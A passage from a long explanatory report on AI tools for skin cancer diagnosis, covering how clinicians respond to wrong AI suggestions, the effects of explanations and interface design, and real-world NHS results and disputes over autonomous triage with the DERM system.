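| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 543 (99%) |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 1,245 (90%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 6 (0.2%) |

The dermatologists kept 86 percent of their correct answers when the AI disagreed, but they also kept 90 percent of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Much of their apparent vigilance against wrong suggestions may have been reluctance to change their minds. Their overall accuracy rose by only 1 percentage point.

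Wrong advice also does harm when it confirms a dermatologist's mistake. In the 546 cases where both the dermatologist and the AI were wrong, the dermatologists corrected only three of their answers. If the AI had been right, they might have corrected about a tenth, or 55. By that estimate, the wrong advice prevented about 50 corrections, in addition to overturning 82 correct answers. The estimate is rough because the lesions with wrong advice were harder. The dermatologists' first answers were right 51 percent of the time on these and 67 percent on the others. Küper and colleagues also counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of the answers counted as mistakes only expressed doubt.

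Quiz teams behaved similarly in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). When a team's first answer was correct, wrong AI advice misled it only 1.7 percent of the time. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team did not adopt correct advice 64.5 percent of the time.

### What wrong advice does to accuracy

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues had clinicians diagnose pigmented growths before and after seeing a model's probabilities for seven conditions. Seeing the model's real output typically raised their accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. When the researchers switched the probabilities so that a random wrong condition ranked highest, accuracy fell by 6.3 points, and even experts did worse than they had alone.

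In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) reported a more reassuring result for rashes and other inflammatory diseases. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, dermatologists and primary care physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

General practitioners did much worse in a small British experiment, reported in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021). Fifty of them assessed ten lesions, and the AI misdiagnosed two, calling one benign lesion malignant and one malignant lesion benign. Only 10 percent of the doctors rejected the wrong diagnoses. Some of the researchers work for Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, but the result is unfavourable to such tools.

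*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiments. Members of the public decided whether photographs showed a melanoma or a mole, and primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of conditions in their own words.

| Experiment | Readers | Change with correct advice, in points | Change with wrong advice, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
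| Tschandl and colleagues | 155 clinicians with varied experience | +9.5 (all real advice) | −6.3 |
| Groh and colleagues | 296 dermatologists | +9 (all advice) | −1.2 |
| Groh and colleagues | 350 primary care physicians | +9 (all advice) | −1.2 |
| Micocci and colleagues | 50 general practitioners | +13 to +17 | −24 |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | +3 | −7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | +21 (all advice) | About 0 |
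| Xu and colleagues | 623 members of the public | +9 to +13 | −15 to −21 |

The primary care physicians in the two large experiments appear resilient to wrong suggestions partly because few of their diagnoses were correct to begin with. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 13 percent of the time in Groh's experiment and 11.5 percent in Xu's. On the two lesions with wrong advice, the British general practitioners' diagnostic accuracy fell from 46 to 22 percent, and the share who chose the right management fell from 54 to 25 percent.

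Accuracy also stays the same when a doctor switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. In Groh's experiment, when none of a doctor's own three diagnoses was right, dermatologists made the AI's wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis in 10 percent of cases, and primary care physicians did so in 14 percent. Such a switch can still harm a patient, for example if the original diagnosis called for a biopsy and the new one calls for steroid cream.

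The doctors in Groh's study also learned the correct diagnosis after every image, so they had regular reminders that the tool could be wrong. In a clinic, a doctor may not hear for years that a mole was a melanoma.

Doctors can make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its suggestion, so a shared error isn't always automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a randomised experiment, outside dermatology, that measured how often this happens. When the AI was wrong and doctors saw its suggestion, their diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent). When the AI was wrong but the software hid its suggestion, their diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40 percent). The difference could be due to chance, and without the hidden group, all 29 matches might have looked like automation bias.

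People may also defer to advice in general, not only to advice from machines. In *Do as AI say* (2021), another experiment outside dermatology, physicians often failed to reject inaccurate advice, whether they were told it came from an AI or a colleague.

### Experience and skin tone

Experience reduces the risk of accepting a wrong suggestion but doesn't eliminate it. In Tschandl's study, the least experienced clinicians changed 26 percent of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, compared with 15 percent for experts. When experts disagreed with the AI, they changed their diagnosis 30 percent of the time if they were confident and 54 percent if they weren't. Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who followed the AI more often than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. In Micocci's study, general practitioners who regularly used a dermatoscope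 were better at rejecting the wrong advice.

The most striking figures come from mammography. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read scans with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 percent for inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent for very experienced ones.

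AI has a less consistent effect on diagnosis across skin tones. Without AI, both dermatologists and primary care physicians in Groh's experiment were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The AI model was about equally accurate on all skin tones, but its suggestions widened the gap by 5 points among primary care physicians. They had no clear effect on the gap among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suspect that primary care physicians know less about which conditions they can rule out on dark skin.

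In Xu's experiments, the accuracy gap between light and dark skin shrank from 3.2 to 1.7 points for the public and from about 4.6 to 2.9 points for physicians, though the physicians' figures are too imprecise to be sure of an improvement. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Groh's to the quality of the advice. Their tool for physicians was right about 79 percent of the time, while the tool that widened the gap in Groh's experiment was right 47 percent of the time. Both analyses combine correct and wrong suggestions, so they don't show whether doctors overlook more AI errors on dark skin.

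### Are related errors more convincing?

No direct evidence shows that doctors accept a wrong but related diagnosis more often than an unrelated one. Tschandl and colleagues chose their wrong labels at random and reported the results together. In Xu's experiment with the public, every wrong suggestion was a confusion between melanoma and a mole. People accepted such related errors, but the experiment included no unrelated ones for comparison.

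*Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) also argues that believable errors are more dangerous, but does not test this. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) provides some indirect support. Participants rated an AI about 12 points lower when it missed someone who was easy to see than when the miss was understandable. A doctor might similarly lose trust in a tool that calls a melanoma chickenpox but forgive one that calls it a mole. However, the participants were judging the AI's performance, not deciding whether to follow its advice.

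Displaying probabilities could also help doctors keep a correct diagnosis when the AI's first choice is wrong. Clinicians in Tschandl's study usually stuck to a diagnosis that differed from the AI's first choice only if the AI ranked theirs second or third. When a model confuses two similar conditions, the true one will often be second on the list, and a doctor who has already thought of it may be encouraged to see it there. When the model makes a more serious error, the true condition may be near the bottom.

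To test this directly, researchers could show doctors the same lesions with different wrong suggestions, such as a related condition, an unrelated look-alike and an outright error, all displayed with the same confidence. Another group would see no suggestion. The doctors would record a diagnosis and a management plan before and after seeing the suggestion. Researchers could then distinguish cases where it changed a correct diagnosis from cases where it reinforced a wrong one, and count the changes that could cause harm.

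Suppose doctors abandoned 14 percent of their correct diagnoses when the AI wrongly suggested a related condition, and 7 percent when its suggestion was clearly wrong. Researchers would need about 300 correct first diagnoses for each kind of error to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, and more if each doctor supplied several. Tschandl and colleagues could start by sorting their existing data by the wrong label each clinician saw.

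### Explanations and displayed probabilities

Explanations are supposed to help people judge whether a suggestion is sound. In Xu's experiment with the public, paragraphs written by a chatbot were the most persuasive kind.

| What people saw | AI right, in points | AI wrong, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the areas that influenced the model | +9.5 | −15.3 |
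| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Chatbot's written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations gave the best average result, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the answer alone, because the tool was right for ten of each person's twelve images. By these figures, the explanations would stop being the better choice if the tool were right less than about 58 percent of the time. Most of the average improvement with AI came from recognising moles. Since half the images were melanomas, the share of melanomas recognised can have risen by only about 1 point.

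Explanations can make similar conditions harder to tell apart. In one of Xu's examples, the tool labelled an atypical mole as melanoma, and the chatbot supported this by pointing out that the mole's two halves didn't match. Mismatched halves are a warning sign of melanoma, but they are also common in atypical moles. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

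The physicians improved most when they saw only the prediction, although the difference between this and seeing written explanations could be due to chance. Written explanations did make their confidence match their accuracy more closely. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, reports that explanations increase dermatologists' confidence and their trust in AI decisions. Küper's dermatologists corrected more of their own errors if they trusted the tool, but they also gave up more correct answers.

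Clinicians in Tschandl's study were more likely to switch to the AI's diagnosis when it assigned that diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. Switching for this reason is sensible only if the probabilities are reliable. Young and colleagues found that a melanoma model was right 77 percent of the time on a set of clinic images, although its confidence implied 91 percent.

Few studies have tested replacing exact names with broad categories. In Tschandl's experiment, showing doctors a probability for each of seven conditions raised their accuracy from 63.6 to 77.0 percent, while showing them only the probability of malignancy didn't improve it. But the doctors had to name the condition, and a probability of malignancy doesn't identify it. That single probability might be more useful for deciding whether to do a biopsy. Probabilities from an AI trained with rewards might also help with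 that decision, since they improved dermatologists' management choices in Barata's experiment.

Dermatologists say they would be cautious with broad AI answers such as "benign" or "malignant". *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76 percent said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if AI called it malignant. When they suspected cancer and AI said benign, 73 percent said they would be no less likely to biopsy. If dermatologists do what they say, this would catch many missed melanomas. In Micocci's study, general practitioners followed wrong advice both when AI called malignant lesions benign and when it called benign lesions malignant.

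### Who answers first, and how easy it is to disagree

Doctors who record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Xu and colleagues tested whether the order matters by randomly assigning people to answer before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. Everyone then reconsidered each image, and final accuracy was about the same either way. According to the paper's abstract, however, when the AI's advice was wrong, people who saw it first did worse.

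The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who got every case wrong in which the AI was wrong. Among physicians who saw chatbot explanations, this share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. This is weak evidence, because the 153 physicians were split across eight versions of the experiment, or about 19 in each, so the gap is about four people. The label also covers physicians who were wrong for other reasons. At an unaided accuracy of 11.5 percent, about three in four would count as deferential even if they had ignored the AI.

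Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion doesn't prevent automation bias. The dermatologists in Küper's study and the general practitioners in Micocci's all did this, and many still changed correct answers. But the record lets a clinic see which correct diagnoses its doctors changed after seeing the suggestion.

The placement of buttons on the screen also affected accuracy. Groh and colleagues gave doctors three buttons, one of which made the AI's suggestion their leading diagnosis. When they moved that button from the top to the bottom, doctors used it 9 points less often and adopted fewer correct suggestions. As a result, accuracy fell by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 for primary care physicians, about as much as the AI had improved it.

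The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. If rejecting a diagnosis means typing a justification while accepting it takes one click, a busy doctor may accept a doubtful one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure didn't make pathologists abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the errors more severe when they did.

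### Loss of skill after long use

Doctors may become worse at catching errors if the AI does most of the diagnosing. The evidence for this comes from gastroenterology. In a talk to dermatologists reported in HMP Global Learning Network's *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026), Ryan Stidham described studies in which doctors became worse at detecting disease unaided after working with AI.

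The concern that AI could weaken dermatologists' diagnostic skills is still mostly opinion. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* (2026) warns that over-reliance could erode the pattern recognition the specialty depends on. Physicians interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025) worried most about younger colleagues. To measure any loss, researchers would have to test dermatologists' unaided diagnosis before and after months of using AI, and compare them with colleagues who hadn't used it.

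People can also learn diagnostic clues from AI. Tschandl and colleagues noticed that their network gave unusual weight to the often sun-damaged skin around actinic keratoses. After they taught medical students to look there, the students' accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5 to 47.3 percent. However, the students were learning a specific clue rather than receiving a finished diagnosis for every patient.

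### Patients who act alone

The patient mentioned earlier, whose shingles was misidentified as eczema in a Gemini printout, had sent the chatbot close-up photographs and described the rash as itchy. Bronfenbrenner, the dermatologist who saw him, attributed the error partly to this limited information, according to Dermatology Times. A close-up can hide the band of rash on one side of the body that often distinguishes shingles. Bronfenbrenner had not yet seen a patient who failed to seek care for a dangerous lesion because of AI, but expected to. Dermatologists can easily miss such cases, because a patient reassured by a chatbot may never make an appointment.

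Naming a condition correctly doesn't necessarily help people decide what to do. In a randomised trial published in *JAMA Dermatology*, 2,345 American adults looked at photographs of skin problems. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) reports that 22.8 percent of answers were correct with an AI tool, compared with 7.9 percent with an ordinary web search. When the same kind of tool secretly showed dermatologists' suggestions, still only 36.2 percent were correct. Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) describes the gains in choosing the next step as modest, and Lutton writes that participants' understanding of the next step did not improve. Because the participants were judging photographs, the trial can't show what they would do about a rash of their own.

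Some people who use apps at home later see a doctor. A Dutch study described by MDedge compared 18,960 users of the SkinVision app with 56,880 non-users. The users were more likely to be diagnosed with skin cancer or a precancerous condition, but also with a harmless growth. One of the researchers said the users included people who were very worried about their skin, so some might have seen a doctor anyway. Only about 1 percent of the people who could use the app through their insurance did.

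The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) reports a survey in which more than 2,300 British patients, members of the public and general practitioners chose between hypothetical tools. Every group cared most about avoiding missed cancers, especially the general practitioners. Participants also wanted developers to test tools on a wide range of skin tones, and they preferred tools used by professionals in a surgery to ones that patients use alone at home. Micocci's results suggest that having a general practitioner with little dermatology experience use the tool may protect patients less than they expect.

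## What has happened in clinics that use these tools?

Most of the evidence from everyday care concerns DERM, which English hospitals use to sort urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer. Skin Analytics, the London company that makes it, says DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients and found more than 25,000 cancers, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*. In the early deployments, a dermatologist also reviewed every case. Some hospitals now use DERM for autonomous triage, in which a patient can go home without a dermatologist looking at the case.

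### From referral to discharge

A patient's route usually has five steps:

1. A general practitioner (GP) finds a suspicious lesion and makes an urgent referral.
2. At an imaging appointment, staff photograph the lesion, for example with a smartphone and a dermoscopy lens.
3. DERM returns one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, Bowen's disease, basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis, atypical mole or benign.
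4. If the label is suspicious, the patient gets an appointment with a dermatologist. Each hospital decides how to handle the less serious labels, such as actinic keratosis.
5. If the label is benign, a dermatologist checks the photographs before the hospital discharges the patient. This check is called the second read, and autonomous triage leaves it out.

Many lesions cannot go through DERM. At the hospital in north-west England that Earnshaw and colleagues studied, the exclusions were patients under 18, patients with four or more lesions, and lesions that were wider than 2.3 centimetres, ulcerated, already biopsied, or obscured by hair, a tattoo or a scar. DERM also doesn't assess lesions on the genitals, palms, soles, or mucous membranes such as the lining of the mouth.

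Leaving out palms and soles is a sensible precaution, since doctors and models both tend to miss melanomas there. But it also means DERM's results don't cover some of the melanomas that are hardest to recognise.

### The first 1,230 lesions at one hospital

Earnshaw and colleagues recorded what happened to the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their hospital, over three months from November 2024.

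| Route | Lesions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a dermatologist's clinic | 711 | 318 biopsies |
| Second read of DERM's answer | 311 | 231 discharged, 80 sent to a clinic, 35 biopsies |
| Remote review because DERM couldn't use the picture | 208 | Discharge or a clinic appointment |

In all, 274 lesions (22 percent) left the pathway without an in-person appointment. For biopsied lesions, the researchers compared both DERM's label and the clinic dermatologist's diagnosis with the pathologist's.

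| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancer | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 21% | 61% |
| Positive predictive value | 46.5% | 62.1% |
| Exact diagnosis right, of 318 | 91 (29%) | 196 (62%) |
| Lesion family right, of 318 | 164 (52%) | 240 (75%) |

The first two rows cover 148 cancers, of which DERM missed 7 and the dermatologists 17. The dermatologists were counted as missing a cancer if the first diagnosis they wrote on the surgical request form was a harmless condition. They still arranged a biopsy for all 17, because the comparison includes only biopsied lesions. The table therefore compares DERM's decision to flag a lesion with a dermatologist's first diagnosis, and it doesn't show that DERM would catch cancers in patients whom dermatologists discharge.

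The dermatologists also had an advantage, because they met the patients in person and could see DERM's label before giving their own diagnosis. Since they could see the label, their answers weren't independent of DERM's.

### Why DERM flags well and names badly

DERM's low score for naming is partly deliberate. Earnshaw and colleagues give the example of a lesion with a 95 percent chance of being a harmless mole and a 5 percent chance of being a melanoma. At the 50-to-1 harm ratio used earlier, a 5 percent chance is enough to justify a biopsy, so a tool designed to be cautious labels the lesion "melanoma" so that a doctor sees it. Out of 100 such lesions, the label is wrong 95 times, but all five melanomas reach a dermatologist. A tool designed to give the most likely diagnosis would be right 95 times but would miss the five melanomas.

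A hospital can adjust how cautious DERM is, but the same word serves as both a diagnosis and an instruction to refer, so a dermatologist who reads "melanoma" on the record may not know which is meant. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign" to reduce the risk of automation bias.

Caution can't explain all the wrong names, though. Under the study's rules, calling a mole a melanoma still counts as a family match, so DERM would have had a high score for family matches if it mostly made that kind of error. Subtracting the exact matches from the family matches gives the following split.

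| Of 318 biopsied lesions | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Exact diagnosis | 91 | 196 |
| Wrong name, right family | 73 | 44 |
| Wrong family | 154 | 78 |

Only about a third of DERM's errors were diagnoses related to the correct one, much the same proportion as for the dermatologists. For nearly half of all the lesions, DERM's diagnosis was in the wrong family. Earnshaw and colleagues suspect that the photographs were worse than those DERM was trained on, which may explain some of these errors. DERM's short list of labels probably contributes as well, since it doesn't include seborrheic keratosis or dermatofibroma.

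These were also difficult lesions. A dermatologist had already examined each one and decided it needed a biopsy, which excluded the plainly harmless ones. The referring GPs named the right condition in 71 of 316 cases (22 percent), slightly fewer than DERM.

### The cancers that DERM called harmless

Four of the lesions that went to a second read were cancers that DERM had labelled benign. One was a squamous cell carcinoma and three were basal cell carcinomas. If DERM had triaged these patients autonomously, the hospital would have discharged them.

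The three cancers that DERM labelled actinic keratosis were two basal cell carcinomas and an invasive melanoma. A dermatologist saw all three patients, but the melanoma might have gone unnoticed for months at a hospital that gives patients with that label low priority.

The melanoma is the most serious of the seven errors because melanoma needs surgery, while the condition it was confused with is treated with a cream. The two conditions are unrelated, so this error doesn't fit the idea that dangerous confusions occur within a family of related conditions. The five basal cell carcinomas matter much less, because delayed treatment more often leads to a larger operation than to death.

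The study is too small to establish how often such errors happen. If DERM would have discharged all 311 lesions in the second read, the four cancers amount to a rate of 1.3 percent, but the true rate could easily be a third of that or twice as high.

NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, a larger study for the Department of Health and Social Care, found fewer cancers among the cases DERM proposed to discharge. At its four sites, second readers overturned 36 percent of the proposed discharges, or 754 cases. Seven of these were cancers, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas, which is about one cancer for every 300 proposed discharges. The second readers sent on more than 100 patients for each cancer they found, and hospital dermatologists then discharged 41 percent of the 754.

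### How the choice of cases changes the result

Skin Analytics publishes much better figures from its own monitoring. In October 2026 the company said that DERM rules out skin cancer correctly 99.5 percent of the time and finds about 98 percent of cancers. The data come from *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a conference poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and four other company employees that covers 31 care pathways between December 2023 and November 2025.

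The 99.5 percent is a negative predictive value, so about one in 200 of the lesions that DERM clears is a cancer. A tool that cleared every lesion would score 89 percent, because cancers made up about 11 percent of the lesions with a known outcome.

The company's sensitivity of about 98 percent is close to the 95.3 percent that Earnshaw and colleagues found, and chance could explain most of the gap because the smaller study had only 148 cancers. The accounts seem to conflict on specificity because they counted different harmless lesions.

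| Harmless lesions counted | Share that DERM called benign |
|---|---|
| With a biopsy, north-west England hospital | 21% |
| With a biopsy, maker's monitoring data | 24% |
| Diagnosed by eye, maker's monitoring data | 87% |

The maker's and the hospital's results are almost the same for lesions that were biopsied. Nearly all of the difference comes from lesions that a dermatologist could recognise as harmless without a biopsy. The 87 percent is a guide to how many easy cases DERM could handle in place of a dermatologist. For lesions that worry a dermatologist, the relevant figure is 24 percent, and DERM is little help in avoiding surgery.

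Small samples can distort sensitivity as well. EADV's *AI software shows significant improvement in skin cancer detection, new study shows* (2023) reported a 100 percent detection rate for melanoma, based on 59 cases. As with the phone apps that caught every melanoma, a perfect score in such a small sample may be partly luck. In McLauchlan and colleagues' data, which included 1,889 melanomas, DERM missed about 3 in 100.

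### Missed cancers that nobody counts

All of these figures share a weakness called verification bias. Doctors rarely biopsy lesions that look harmless, so a study counts any cancer among them as a lesion the tool correctly cleared.

The effect can be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals with 65 cancers, the tool flags 59 of the cancers and clears 6. Suppose only one of those six patients comes back to the same hospital before the study ends.

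| | True result | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 59 | 59 |
| Cancers missed | 6 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 98% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.2% | 99.9% |

Earnshaw and colleagues' study has the same problem, because none of the 274 lesions that left the pathway early had a biopsy there. If DERM had cleared three more cancers among them, its sensitivity would fall from 95.3 to 93.4 percent.

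McLauchlan and colleagues tried to avoid the bias by having a dermatologist review every lesion. This would catch many errors that only DERM makes. But a melanoma that both DERM and the dermatologist miss still counts as benign, and Cino and colleagues' results suggest that such shared errors are likely. Also, 22.5 percent of the lesions DERM assessed had no recorded outcome.

The remaining check is to trace patients for long enough after discharge to detect mistakes. The government-commissioned evaluation found no sign of wrong discharges among patients who returned within six months, but that is too short a period for melanoma, given the typical delays of 19 months or more in the German registry.

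NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper on DERM by the firm Edge Health, reported 24 lesions for which patients came back after DERM had assessed the lesion and a dermatologist had discharged the patient. The average gap was 16 months. The lesions included one melanoma, four squamous cell carcinomas and six basal cell carcinomas. Some may have become cancerous after the first assessment. Seven had a biopsy both times, and the first biopsy had suggested a benign lesion.

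Autonomous triage makes wrong discharges harder to count. Nearly everything known about DERM's wrong discharges comes from the second read, so a hospital that drops it loses that information as well as the safeguard. The hospital can then learn of a miss only if the patient returns or if someone checks discharged patients' names against cancer records.

### Is DERM as safe as a dermatologist?

The most quoted comparison between DERM and dermatologists also comes from the white paper. The white paper reports a negative predictive value for melanoma of 99.8 percent for DERM and 98.9 percent for dermatologists who examine patients in person, and concludes that DERM is at least as good.

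DERM's figure comes from 33,693 lesions in ten hospital pathways, 835 of them melanomas. DERM labelled 59 of these melanomas as something else. It labelled 19 of the 59 as another suspicious condition, usually squamous cell carcinoma, so those patients would still have seen a dermatologist. It did not flag the other 40. Seventeen of the 40 were melanomas in situ, which have not grown below the outer layer of skin, and eight were lentigo maligna, a slow-growing early form. But ten were superficial spreading melanomas and one was a nodular melanoma, a type that tends to grow quickly.

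The evidence for the dermatologists' figure is much weaker. Edge Health first pooled 19 studies, but melanoma was more than three times as common in those studies as among DERM's patients, which lowers the negative predictive value. To make the comparison fair, it kept only the two studies with a similar share of melanomas, which had 1,714 lesions in total.

The target in those two studies seems to have been easy to meet. They would have included about 46 melanomas. If the dermatologists cleared between 80 and 95 percent of the lesions, a negative predictive value of 98.9 percent means they missed roughly 15 to 18 of the 46, or at least a third. In the 2025 meta-analysis described earlier, experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy missed 14 in 100 melanomas.

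The white paper proposes 99 percent as a safety standard. If 25 of 1,000 lesions were melanomas, a tool that cleared 800 lesions could miss eight melanomas, almost a third, and still meet the standard. DERM does far better than that, but the standard would do little to exclude a worse tool.

The comparison doesn't establish that DERM is safer than a dermatologist, because it involves different patients and DERM's count leaves out melanomas that both DERM and the reviewing doctor missed. It does suggest that dermatologists miss some melanomas. NHS England's white paper lists, under "additional melanoma recognition", 106 lesions that DERM labelled melanoma and a dermatologist had judged benign from photographs. All 106 patients eventually had a biopsy, but four had been marked for discharge and reached a clinic only because they had another suspicious lesion.

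### Results from other tools

DermaSensor, the handheld probe, has a more modest role, because the GP still decides whether to refer the patient. Its results resemble DERM's on difficult lesions. It missed no cancers in the test by Jaklitsch and colleagues, but only 16 percent of its warnings were right. A GP who referred every patient it flagged would send dermatologists almost as many people as one who referred everyone. The maker, DermaSensor (2026), has announced European clearance and a collaboration with the NHS, so British results may follow.

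In a newer study, Skin Analytics tested another of its products, DERM+, only on lesions that doctors had chosen for biopsy. The tool detected 93.7 percent of melanomas, 100 percent of squamous cell carcinomas and 99.2 percent of basal cell carcinomas, according to Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026). Choosing lesions this way largely removes verification bias, because a pathologist can examine each one. But it leaves out the cancers that no doctor suspected, which are the ones a triage tool would most need to catch.

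In DermEngine's *Can AI help skin cancer pathways maintain high sensitivity* (2026), the maker of DermDx, a rival to DERM, reports that the tool flagged 296 of 298 cancers in a blinded NHS study of 1,024 lesions. Cancers made up 29 percent of those lesions, several times the usual share among urgent referrals, so the result may not carry over to the usual mix of referrals.

None of these studies measured whether patients were better off. A Dutch trial of nearly 20,000 people in one health insurance plan came closer. People with free access to an AI skin app were no more likely to be diagnosed with skin cancer within a year than those without free access, but they made more visits for harmless lesions, The Hospitalist reports. The lack of an increase in diagnoses makes it more likely that the extra cancers among SkinVision users in the earlier Dutch comparison were due to who chose to use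 the app rather than to the app itself.

Randomised trials of AI in dermatology are rare. Ivanovic and colleagues reviewed 30 studies published over 22 years and found only three that were randomised trials or analyses based on one. In one of the three, AI-assisted monitoring of patients was about as accurate as the usual approach but not cost-effective over two years.

### The dispute over autonomous triage

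In October 2026, the South East region of NHS England began to introduce DERM in all 18 of its hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. The rollout covers another 9 million people and runs for three years, according to Stanciuc. Skin Analytics calls it the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in the NHS's history. The company estimates that hospitals could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment, though the same announcement also gives a figure of up to 40 percent. It expects this to free about 27,000 appointments a year.

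The case for using these tools begins with rising demand and longer waits. The white paper reports that urgent skin cancer referrals in England rose by 170 percent in ten years, while the average wait for routine dermatology treatment rose from 7 weeks in 2016 to 17 in 2024. Most people referred urgently turn out to have nothing serious. In *Exploring the future*, NHS England calls using AI to identify them "a neat solution", then asks whether it would be safe.

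In NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, Skin Analytics argues that the present system already harms people. The company told NICE, which advises the NHS on new treatments, that one in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas is on a non-urgent pathway, which has a backlog of 441,000 appointments. Dermatologists could see these patients sooner if they spent less time on harmless lesions. The company adds that the delays disproportionately affect older, Black and Asian patients.

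Patients assessed with DERM may also learn sooner that a lesion is harmless. According to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology*, results often come on the same day.

It is less clear whether waiting times get shorter. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced an AI triage system. It found no consistent improvement in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days from referral to diagnosis, with some trusts getting better and others getting worse. This seriously weakens the argument that the tools reduce waiting times, but does not refute it. The 28-day target covers urgent referrals, so the study could have missed gains for patients on routine lists. Trusts that kept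 the second read would also have saved less of their dermatologists' time.

Much of the benefit may come from using photographs rather than from the AI. Staff in the government-commissioned evaluation said that services using DERM had transformed their capacity, but NIHR ARC KSS could not tell how much of this was due to DERM and how much to dermatologists working from pictures. In its economic model, picture-based review without AI returned £2.50 for every pound spent, compared with £1.70 for DERM in hospitals. The £2.50 figure is probably too high because it was based on unusually good services. Removing the second read raised DERM's return only to £2.00.

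The main argument against autonomous use is that the second read finds cancers. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that ending human review may be premature. A rough estimate is possible for the South East if we assume that each of the 27,000 appointments represents one lesion that DERM discharges.

| Rate of cancers among DERM's discharges | Cancers sent home per 27,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 300 (government-commissioned evaluation) | 90 |
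| 1 in 200 (maker's monitoring data) | 135 |
| 4 in 311 (north-west England hospital) | About 350 |

Most of the missed cancers would be basal cell carcinomas, if the earlier pattern holds. The maker's data put the rate for melanoma at about 1 in 1,000, which would mean around 27 missed melanomas a year. A human second reader would also miss some of these cancers, so removing that reader would not cause all of the misses.

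Those losses must be weighed against the cancers that dermatologists might find earlier with the time they save. Nobody has measured how many there would be. Finding a few dozen serious cancers sooner seems quite possible with 27,000 extra appointments, but only if hospitals give them to people on routine waiting lists. If new urgent referrals fill the appointments instead, patients bear the added risk and the waiting lists stay the same.

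Patients and staff seem comfortable with DERM as long as a person checks its decisions to discharge patients. In the government-commissioned evaluation, 85 percent of the patients surveyed rated the service good or very good, and 13 percent were uncomfortable with AI helping to determine their diagnosis. Patients and staff found the human check reassuring, and some staff did not want to give it up.

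## What should be tested before a tool is used on patients?

No single test can show that a skin-diagnosis tool is safe. Testing on stored photographs can show that a model mistakes melanomas for moles, but not that clinic staff use the wrong lens or that doctors look less closely once the screen shows "benign". The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive. In the early steps, the tool doesn't affect anyone's care, so its mistakes harm nobody.

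### State who uses the tool and what happens next

*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* recommends that every study of a new tool state who will use it, on which patients, at what point in their care, and what action follows the result. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) give these details for the tool DERM at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, a report on 14,500 cases. Some of these researchers work for DERM's maker.

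| Question | Answer at the two hospitals |
|---|---|
| Who takes the picture? | A clinical photographer or healthcare assistant |
| With what? | An iPhone 6S or 11 with a polarised dermoscopy lens |
| Which lesions are unsuitable? | Rashes, lesions under nails or wider than 15 millimetres, and the other kinds that DERM excludes, as described earlier |
| What if DERM calls all of a patient's lesions benign? | A dermatologist checks the case within 48 hours and can overturn the discharge |
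| What if any lesion gets another label, or DERM can't assess it? | The patient stays on the urgent pathway |
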